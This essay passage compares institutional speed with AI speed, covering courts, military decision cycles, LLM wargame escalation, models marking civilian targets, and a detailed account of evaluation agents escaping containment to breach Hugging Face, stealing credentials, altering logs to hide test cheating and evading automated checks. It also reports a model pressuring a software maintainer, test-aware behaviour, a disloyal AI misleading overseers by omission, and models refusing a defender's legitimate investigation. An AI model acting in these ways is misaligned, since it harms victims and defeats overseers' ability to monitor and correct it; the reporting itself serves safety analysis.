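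A court that acted as fast as an agent would be a bad court. Part of the time a case takes goes to letting the other side reply, examining evidence and allowing an appeal, and this deliberation improves the decision. In *Law at the speed of innovation*, Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge, writes that courts and legislatures are deliberative by design. Backlogs also delay cases, but without improving decisions. The same essay describes the courts as backlogged, with judges who must divide their attention among many kinds of case and can't study every new technology in depth.

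One way to tell protective delays from wasted time is to ask what would happen without the delay. If a party would lose the chance to answer an accusation, or the judge would make more mistakes, the delay protects somebody. If the same judge would reach the same decision on the same evidence, only sooner, the time is wasted.

By this test, the *New York Times* case contains both kinds of delay. Part of the dispute is over access to records of millions of users' chatbot conversations, and those users have an interest in a judge who thinks carefully before handing the records over. Arguments over which court should hear a case have held up some of the other copyright suits, and such arguments are harder to defend when they take many months. Wilf-Townsend argues that even complex and novel cases don't inherently need to take so long, and that judges already have the means to shorten them.

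Rulemaking is similar. The DMV's December 2025 revisions reflected comments from that spring, so the consultation did change the rules. But the process took a year from the formal proposal, and the second round of comments accounted for only 15 days of it. Much of the remaining time presumably went on reading, redrafting and internal approval, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it was necessary. The stalled court rules on AI may not be a failure. If lawyers and judges can't agree on what counts as AI, a hasty definition could do more harm than another year without a rule.

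An institution can also act first and hold the fair hearing afterwards. The DMV stopped Waymo's freeway rides and is now letting the company make its case, and a preliminary injunction takes effect before the trial. This approach makes sense when waiting could kill people and a mistaken stop would do little harm, such as making taxi rides longer. It is much harder to justify if a mistaken stop would switch off all of an AI company's models.

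## Whether AI outpaces military decision-making

The best-known military theory about the problem of deciding too slowly comes from aerial combat. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, first developed it to explain how pilots made good decisions in the Korean War, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). He described fighting as a repeated cycle, often called the "OODA loop", with four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means using experience and a mental picture of the enemy to work out what the observations imply. The pilot then chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out, which changes the situation and starts the next cycle.

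*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) explains that if two sides are otherwise equal, the one that completes the decision cycle faster wins. Suppose a headquarters needs four hours for each cycle and its enemy needs one. At noon its scouts report an undefended bridge, and at four o'clock its troops attack. By then the enemy has had time for four cycles and may have mined the bridge or already crossed it, so the attack is based on outdated information. The headquarters must then make its next decision from the puzzling results of the last one, and its understanding of the battle can get worse with every cycle. Military writers say that the faster side has gotten inside its opponent's loop.

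### Limits of a shorter cycle

Deciding faster doesn't help when the decision is based on a wrong picture of the situation. The Khwarezmian army that marched south to meet Jochi's feint would have gained nothing by setting out a day earlier. *Agile, Antifragile* also argues that Boyd's model leaves out planning and delays within the command system, and so overemphasizes speed. Computer networks may make inaccurate information more of a problem. *Supremacy by Accelerated Warfare through the Comprehension Barrier and Beyond* (2018) argues that in cyber conflict, where attackers are anonymous and events move at computer speed, the observations that start the cycle are likely to be inaccurate.

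Faster decisions save less of the total time when forces are slow to carry them out. If officers take four hours to plan a move and their brigade takes 20 hours to make it, an AI that planned instantly would cut the total only from 24 hours to 20. But on a ship under missile attack, the crew might need 30 seconds to decide and the gun two seconds to fire, so an AI that decided instantly would cut the total from 32 seconds to two.

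This may be why military experts disagree about how widely Boyd's cycle applies. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) asked a group of them whether it suits operations that link the sensors and weapons of all the US services. Several thought it did. One thought it was potentially useful only for tactics, and another noted that there is usually enough warning before the fighting starts to make decisions without rushing.

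### The pressure to delegate

Commanders gain most from handing a decision to a machine when deciding is the slowest step. The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined how this could affect a crisis in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which introduces a talk on the same subject, highlights that autonomous weapons may act faster and that people may have less control over the weapons' choices.

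In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains how the pressure could spread from ordinary weapons to nuclear ones. A country that fears losing a conventional war before its leaders can think may adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. It may also authorize local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Both policies save time by removing chances to discover a mistake. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

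Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, doesn't think countries are in an AI arms race, but in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he warns that military competition could speed up warfare and cause people to lose control of it. He also thinks a mistaken belief in a race could lead countries to skimp on testing. Two automated forces might then escalate by accident, before anyone on either side has chosen to fight. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls the extreme case by its common name, a "flash war".

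In *Speed Kills*, published by Duck of Minerva, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer describe how two rival swarms of armed drones could start fighting by accident. The swarms are operating close together during a severe crisis. Either could destroy the other within seconds, so each has to fire before it loses its weapons. A simple software bug, or sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, sets off a "counter-attack" against an attack that never happened. Nobody could have tested for this, because neither army can rehearse with the other's software. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) calls such failures "normal accidents", which are to be expected in a system whose many parts are tightly linked and hard to see into.

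Suppose each exchange between the swarms takes ten seconds, and the two governments need ten minutes to learn of the fighting, confer and order a halt:

600 seconds ÷ 10 seconds = 60 exchanges

Neither swarm is ahead of the other, but both governments are 60 exchanges behind their own weapons. A stock market can halt all trading when prices collapse, but two enemies have no shared authority that could stop both swarms.

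### Wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a game run by RAND, a US research organisation, in which human players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. Players changed the settings to signal resolve, and the systems' speed then led to escalation that nobody had intended. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate. This was a single exploratory game in which people imagined future machines, so it illustrates one way unintended escalation could happen but can't show how likely it is.

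*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared players simulated by language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The political scientist Kenneth Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

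| Model | Nuclear threats or alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

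Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. It had chosen an action just short of all-out war in one game and a large nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game.

These games are weak evidence about speed, because both sides moved at the same time and a model gained nothing by thinking faster. Some games had a deadline, which is the closest they come to the time pressure Horowitz describes. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. All three models are also well behind the best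 models of late 2026.

The models' tendency to escalate may come from the game's design. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with AI players that set their own goals. The players avoided war, even when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and unlike Payne they let players write their own moves, so they can't tell which change explains the different results. Even if the assigned goal caused the escalation, the result is only mildly reassuring, because armies usually give their forces an objective.

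### Models that pick targets

Tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, suggest that a model's own refusals would be a weak last check if commanders delegate more to AI. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (Vals AI, 2026) describes three tasks: marking targets in drone images, surveying a battlefield by drone, and ranking targets in satellite images of Minab, in Iran. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half the models identified targets as soon as Vals AI asked, and almost all did so when told it was for a game.

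In the survey task, a simulated strike followed whenever a model reported people, and the model then saw the casualties. Most models continued the task. GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and saw images of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers.

EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) describes tests in which Vals AI gave AI models satellite images of a school beside a military complex. A US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models never marked it when Vals AI asked directly, but did so in 28% to 41% of trials when the task was presented as a game. The tests cannshow whether AI had any part in the real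 strike. Vals AI also did not measure how accurate the models would be in a working weapon or ask them to decide whether to fire.

The results measure willingness, but the same models are too slow for the quickest decisions. Vals AI considered general-purpose models impractical for live targeting because of their delay and the limited computing power on a drone. Running the model in a distant data centre adds to the delay, and United Nations University points out that even three seconds can be critical against a hypersonic missile. Claude Fable 5.2 takes almost four minutes to begin an answer at its highest setting, so it would be useless there. But a large model could label thousands of hours of battlefield footage beforehand, and engineers could use the labels to train a small, fast system that fits on the drone.

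### Who authorises a strike

The strongest models are currently better suited to drawing up target lists than to firing weapons, but they can still list targets faster than people can approve them. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not ensure human control, because AI recommendations leave less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

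Suppose ten officers, each working a 12-hour shift, check 1,000 suggested targets a day:

10 × 12 × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 = 7.2 minutes per target

If the software suggests 10,000 targets, each gets 43 seconds. An officer can click "approve" in that time but probably can't find out that a building has become a school. People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right. Horowitz cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid missed and followed its advice when better evidence contradicted it.

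*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't clearly define that phrase or require a person to approve each shot. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) adds that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

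The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more specific in a draft defence bill that it finished in June. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would need a way to intervene or shut a system down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A shutdown control helps with a drone that patrols for hours, but it does little in an exchange that ends in ten seconds. In such an exchange, the useful decisions are made beforehand, about where to send the weapon and what it may attack.

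### Old delegations and deliberate delays

Armed forces let machines make some decisions long before language models existed. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, note that defensive weapons have for years fired at incoming missiles and shells without a human decision, because people are too slow. These weapons have a narrow job. Each protects a small area against objects that behave unlike almost anything else, and its crew can choose when to switch it on. Armed forces could delegate this decision while people kept making the other decisions in the war.

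In 2003, though, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly friendly fire. If a weapon this specialised can make such errors, a system that searches for human targets among civilians will probably make more.

The United States has made the opposite choice for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control such weapons. Horowitz expects most militaries to want human control even without such commitments, since they want weapons that work and leaders dislike limiting their own options. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system was an exception, as it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff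 did not respond.

A country can take longer to decide if it can still retaliate after being hit. Horowitz therefore thinks the risk depends heavily on a country's confidence in its second-strike capability, meaning the nuclear weapons that would survive a first attack. Leaders with submarines safely at sea can wait for better evidence. King Béla had nothing comparable in 1241, when he could lose his capital by delaying half a day. A weaker nuclear power that fears losing everything in the first hour has more reason to automate.

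Automation can also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, analysts need eight minutes to confirm the launch, and carrying out a response takes five. Leaders have 12 minutes to decide. If software could confirm the launch in one minute, they would have 19. But the software would have to be reliable, and there have been so few nuclear attacks that engineers would have to train it on simulated ones.

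### When both sides are fast

The Mongols' advantage depended on slow opponents. A military with AI would have a similar advantage over one without it, at least in tasks where decisions take most of the time. Against an enemy with similar systems, it might have none. Each side would try to act before the other could respond, and the winner might be the side that was better at feeding the other false information. Quick reactions would then be a weakness, because an enemy can manipulate a force that responds instantly to whatever it sees.

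Rivals won't adopt AI at exactly the same pace, so temporary gaps are likely. The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and an internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to help the military move faster, but setting it up will take a year and some help from Congress. A rival that reorganised in six months could gain a lead even with slightly worse models.

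Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415. Vincent points out that France still won the war, around 1453. An advantage in one kind of fighting may not last long enough to decide a war, especially if the enemy survives the first defeats and can copy or counter the new weapon.

### A fast system with different aims

An army's own AI could be a more dangerous opponent than a foreign one if its goals differed from its commanders'. Delegation worked for the Mongols in 1241 because the princes in Poland wanted the same victory as Subotai. They could act without spending days exchanging messages with him. If they had wanted something else, that freedom would have given them the same amount of time to act against him.

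Unlike a foreign army, which has to get past the defender's sensors, the AI would also start inside the defending military, where it might write the reports that commanders read. It would then be doing the observing and much of the orienting for the people who are supposed to supervise it. It could delay their response indefinitely by leaving out a few facts, without having to act especially fast.

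AI weapons that outpace military decision-making are still hypothetical, but analysts have begun to consider them. Vals AI warns that models willing to help with lethal tasks may create catastrophic risks if their aims are wrong, and thinks safety researchers have neglected the problem. RAND has run an exercise, "Robot Insurgency", in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

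Buying more automation, the obvious response to a fast foreign rival, could make a disloyal AI system more dangerous, because new weapons running the same model might share its aims. Deliberate delays are more useful. If a weapon cannot fire until a person approves it through a separate channel, a disloyal system gains little from thinking faster, though it may still deceive that person. Air defences can't wait for approval. Shutting them down during an attack might lose the battle, so commanders would want strong evidence of disloyalty first, and much of that evidence might come from the system they suspect.

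## Surprise and detection

A country can have years of warning and still have no army ready when the enemy arrives. In 1237 a Hungarian Dominican, Friar Julian, travelled east to reach the Magyars who lived near the Volga, but the Mongols had already destroyed their land. According to a modern introduction to his *Letter on the Life of the Tartars*, Julian was in the Russian principalities late that year when Prince Yuri of Vladimir told him that the Mongols were planning to attack Hungary. Yuri also gave him a letter in which the khan threatened the Hungarian king with annihilation.

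So the Mongols' intentions were known. Julian wrote his own letter early in 1238, and *Early Hungarian Information on the Beginning of the Western Campaign of Batu* describes it as full of detail about Mongol tactics and earlier campaigns. The arrival of the Cumans, steppe nomads who had fled from the Mongols, was a second warning. King Béla let them settle in Hungary, and they were useful allies because they were mounted archers who had fought the Mongols. But Hungarians came to resent the king for favouring the Cumans in disputes. In March 1241 people in Pest killed the Cuman leader, Köten, and the Cumans left, plundering as they went.

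Mongol speed seems a poor explanation for Hungary's lack of readiness. Béla had Julian's warning for about three years, and Kyiv fell on 6 December 1240, 96 days before the Mongols broke through the Carpathians. The levy in the example of the king and his lords took three weeks to assemble, so a king with similar arrangements would have had time to assemble it four times after Kyiv fell.

Béla tried to organise resistance, but his army was still not ready in March 1241. This was partly excusable, because nobody could tell him which month the attack would come. A levy had to be fed, and lords who camped all winter waiting for an attack might go home before it came. Once the Mongols had shown where they would cross, their speed mattered because it left Béla only days to act on what he knew.

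### Who knew what at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Klonick blames on careless containment, is an unusually well-documented case of AI agents surprising an institution. At the time, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. The table draws on the dated accounts both companies later published: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

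| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the evaluation continued | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after a second alert | Its security responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | OpenAI |
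| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access on the 13th | Hugging Face, but not OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The public, though not whose agents they were |
| 19 July | OpenAI received an alert about its own network | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

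According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had gained internet access by 26 May, and a team observed some of this at around the same time. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs 54 days later, on 19 July. By that measure, nearly all of the delay came after detection, in deciding what to do.

This is a little harsh, because the agents seen in May were in training runs and had done much less. The alert of 27 June is a fairer starting point. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. That was two weeks before the intrusion and 22 days before OpenAI began shutting down the evaluations.

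One team at OpenAI knew in late May, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that OpenAI knew. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand what the agents had been doing together or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised piece of software, repaired it and let the tests resume two days later. The people deciding whether to restart did not have all the information the company had, which was enough to justify worry.

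The decision of 27 June probably looked better at the time than it does now. ExploitGym exists to measure hacking, so signs of hacking during a run were not obviously out of place. But OpenAI only had to pause a test on its own computers, whereas Béla would have had to feed an army for months based on a friar's report. OpenAI would have lost some research time, but far less than if it had shut down the whole company.

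Hugging Face's delay came at a different step, in connecting the signals it had. It had no warning from OpenAI, and the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days before it cut them off. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority, so the company did not connect them in time. Once it recognized the intrusion, it seems to have acted quickly.

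After the Hugging Face intrusion ended, agents kept working against OpenAI's own network, and that activity, not the intrusion, triggered OpenAI's alert on 19 July. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken considerably longer to discover its part in the intrusion. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened.

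On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the answer, and they settled the matter within a day by comparing what they had found.

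In *The five-day gap*, Cameron thinks the period between the two disclosures deserves more attention than the escape. For five days Hugging Face believed it was under criminal attack. It had a detailed record of the intruder's actions, and its chief executive suspected a leading AI company, but it could not establish who was responsible. The uncertainty lasted seven days if counted from 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents. The Mongols' victims, by contrast, generally knew who had attacked them. Cameron points out that a victim may have to notify clients, insurers and the police before it knows whether it faces a criminal, a foreign state or somebody's experiment.

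### One action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, places the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. That is 107 hours and 46 minutes, or 387,960 seconds:

387,960 ÷ 17,600 ≈ 22 seconds per action

The reported figures are consistent. noze's daily action counts add up to 17,613. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its account of the attack's duration. The whole recorded campaign took about four and a half days, and the agents spent roughly two and a half of those inside Hugging Face. Dividing all the actions by the shorter period gives one every 12 seconds, which overstates their pace.

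The gap between actions also varied a good deal around the 22-second average. The agents took 1,135 recorded actions on 10 July, when they were mostly looking around, and 7,677 on 11 July, when they broke in. The average gap fell from 76 seconds to 11.

The 22-second pace is not very fast, because it combines the actions of the whole group. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that investigated the incident, counted about 700 agents in the attack, which works out at about 25 recorded actions each. The true number of actions is presumably higher, since Hugging Face could count only those it recovered, and the agents joined gradually. Still, no single agent needed to act faster than a person to produce this record.

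Suppose a human intruder takes one action a minute for eight hours a day:

60 × 8 = 480 actions a day

86,400 seconds ÷ 22 ≈ 3,900 actions a day for the agents

3,900 ÷ 480 ≈ 8 people

On average, then, the agents did as much as about eight such intruders, and on the busiest day about 16. A well-organised criminal group could plausibly do the same amount. The agents' advantage was that they worked through the night and the weekend, and nobody had to recruit or pay a team of hackers.

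The weekend may have mattered, since 11 July was a Saturday and Hugging Face cut the agents off on the Monday. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. This could be a coincidence, and OpenAI did have staff on call. But Hugging Face evidently saw a weakness, because one of its first changes was to make sure a serious alert reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

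### Slow people or fast machines

OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. If its staff had stopped the evaluation on 27 June and not resumed it until they understood the problem, those agents would not have reached Hugging Face in July, however fast they were. This is the best evidence that the surprise came mainly from people's failure to act on warnings.

An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues instead that a breach is a race between the attacker's speed and the defender's, and that steps requiring human approval slow the defender down. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded well, but by then the agents had reached private data and stolen credentials. The argument describes Hugging Face's position fairly but fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI's staff had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, and no approval process takes that long unless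 people think the matter is minor.

Imagining slower agents helps separate the two explanations. The Next Web reports that much of the intrusion took place within 13 hours. If that stretch began on Saturday, agents working at half the speed would have needed 26 hours and would probably still have finished before Hugging Face cut them off on Monday. At a fifth of the speed, they would have needed 65 hours and been cut off partway through. A moderate reduction in speed would therefore have changed little. A large one might have spared Hugging Face much of the damage, and stopping the tests in June would have prevented all of it.

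Speed did make delay more harmful once the attack was under way. By the end, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Over the next six days, according to Axios, other agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Slower agents would have given both companies more chances to limit the damage after they missed the first signs.

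How much harm a day's delay does also depends on the day. Between 27 June and 10 July, another day of hesitation did Hugging Face no harm, because the agents had not yet got in. But 44% of the recorded actions took place on 11 July alone. An institution that gets used to harmless delays may therefore wrongly expect later ones to be harmless too. Béla was in a similar position, since three years of waiting had done him no visible harm.

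Hugging Face's engineers emphasize the number of attempts more than their speed. In the technical account that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, they describe the weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human attacker could also have found. Most of the agents' actions failed, but they made so many attempts that a few succeeded, and those few were hard to pick out among thousands of failures. The failures had an effect similar to the feints the Mongols used to draw attention away from the real attack, though the agents did not necessarily intend this.

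### Putting weak signals together

SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each of the agents' early probes fell below Hugging Face's threshold for escalation. A defender who investigated every such signal would have no time for other work, but the signals become useful when somebody considers them together.

Suppose that one time in a thousand, a certain kind of odd event belongs to a real attack, and that each further warning sign is three times as likely during an attack as on a normal day. One sign raises the chance of an attack to about 0.3%, which is still not worth waking anyone for. After five signs:

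odds = 1/1,000 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 0.243

These odds correspond to a probability of about 20%, which is high enough to justify calling someone on a Saturday night. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, and five failed attempts by one agent would not be. It also assumes that all five signs reach the same person or program. At OpenAI, the observations of May, June and early July went to different people, so nobody made this calculation.

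AI can help with this. Hugging Face was already using language models to sort its security alerts, and it discovered the intrusion when that system connected several of them. The company then had AI agents go through the log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face says they reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, while SANS says it took about one day for work that used to take three or four. Most of that time was saved after the attacking agents had lost their access.

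Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Zhou and Freeman tested on household devices, and run it on its own machines. A defender who has not arranged a similar alternative beforehand could lose hours while responding to an attack.

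OpenAI also had a suitable tool, an AI system that monitored models' written reasoning. The company used it in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the ExploitGym evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, since the company improved the monitoring after studying the incident. An alert also does not stop agents by itself. The agents carried on after the alert on 27 June, even though it reached people who understood where it came from.

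### What the logs can and cannot do

Digital actions usually leave records, which gives institutions an advantage that medieval kings lacked. Two weeks after the break-in, Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of actions and date many of them to the minute, while historians still argue about how fast the news of Ögedei's death travelled. A good log also lets investigators look for earlier incidents that everyone missed.

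Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 items from its cybersecurity work and found that several models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic announced the findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

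However, logs can be misleading. SANS describes Hugging Face's records as full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like malicious software. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that a more thorough search later recovered. METR and Redwood also found that some agents had altered records of their actions, mainly to hide their cheating from the program that would score the test. The Next Web reports that the agents made less effort to avoid people than to get past automated checks.

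The two companies might not do as well next time. SANS thinks the agents were easy to notice because nobody had told them to be stealthy, and recommends that companies rehearse for a stealthy attacker. An agent that took 20 plausible actions a day would be much slower than the one in July, but probably harder to catch.

A much smaller incident at Anthropic shows how long a single AI action can go unnoticed. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic included the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October. The tip did little harm because the police had marked it as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported that month.

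Speed played no part in the tip. The model filled in one form, which a person could have done in a few minutes. Yet Anthropic took far longer to notice it than Hugging Face took to notice an attack by hundreds of agents. The attack set off alarms because it was large and hit a company that was defending itself, whereas the tip looked like ordinary web traffic from a model that was supposed to be using the web.

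Tests are meant to reveal such tendencies before a model does any harm, but a test can itself get out of control. In another July incident, the UK's AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

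AISI then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so a supervisor who only questioned the model would have been misled. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use, and the supervisor loses an early warning without knowing it.

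METR raised a broader form of this doubt on 20 October 2026, in its review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (having aims that conflict with their developers' aims). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

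## Physical steps that faster thinking does not shorten

Even an undetected AI agent has to wait for cells to grow, concrete to set or a ship to cross an ocean. Thinking faster does not shorten those waits, so the value of speed depends on how much of a project's time is spent thinking. Amdahl's law, the principle behind Hossenfelder's point about supply chains, gives the exact relationship.

### The arithmetic

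Let a project take one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of it that goes on thinking. Everything else takes 1 − *p*. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, it takes *p*/*s* instead of *p*, and the rest takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the gain:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here are three cases for a project that used to take 100 days:

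| Share spent thinking | Thinking becomes faster by | New length | Speed-up | Limit if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 times | 50.05 days | about 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10.9 days | about 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1.99 days | about 50 times | 100 times |

The 50% project gains the least, even though its thinking speeds up ten times as much as in the other two. If its thinker were a million times faster than a person instead of a thousand, the project would finish only 72 minutes sooner. In the 99% project, thinking and waiting now take about a day each, so faster thinking would still shorten the project a good deal.

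A campaign inside computer networks is probably close to the 99% case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face read files, wrote code and tried again, and nobody had to manufacture or carry anything. A campaign that needs a new factory, laboratory results or troops is closer to the 50% case, or worse.

Digital work can have slow steps too. The Navier–Stokes agents took about 88 hours to find their proof, and the computer check took another 17. If the agents had been 100 times faster but the check had taken just as long, the total would have fallen from 105 hours to about 18, making the whole process only about six times faster. Hackers also have to wait for programs to run, and sometimes for an employee to open an email.

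The time a project still takes matters more to an institution than how much faster it has become. California needed six days to order Waymo off its freeways. A regulator that quick could interrupt the 50-day project or the 11-day one if somebody noticed it near its start, but the two-day project would finish before the regulator could act.

### Redesigning the project

Amdahl's law treats the list of steps as fixed. A common reply is that a fast thinker would choose different steps. Someone who had only watched evolution might have expected a flying machine bigger than any bird to take millions of years. Engineers built one much sooner because they designed it instead of breeding it. In the same way, an AI could search for methods that don't involve a long wait.

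The arithmetic shows why this could work. In the 50% project, let the 50 days of waiting be physical tests. The AI replaces four-fifths of them with simulations, which require ten times as much thinking as the original plan, or 500 days' worth at human speed:

500 ÷ 1,000 + 10 = 10.5 days

The redesign raises the speed-up from two to about 9.5. It would have stretched the project to 510 days for a human team, so nobody would have considered it. A very fast thinker can use plans that require far more thinking than would be practical for people.

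The hard part is finding a substitute that is accurate enough. AlphaZero could practise against itself because a computer can reproduce the rules of chess perfectly. Developers of self-driving cars have no such rules for how pedestrians behave, so they still need real roads, though simulators replace some of the driving. AI research is somewhere in between. An AI could test thousands of ideas on very small models, which train quickly, and save the best for one or two large training runs. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers find out which from the large runs.

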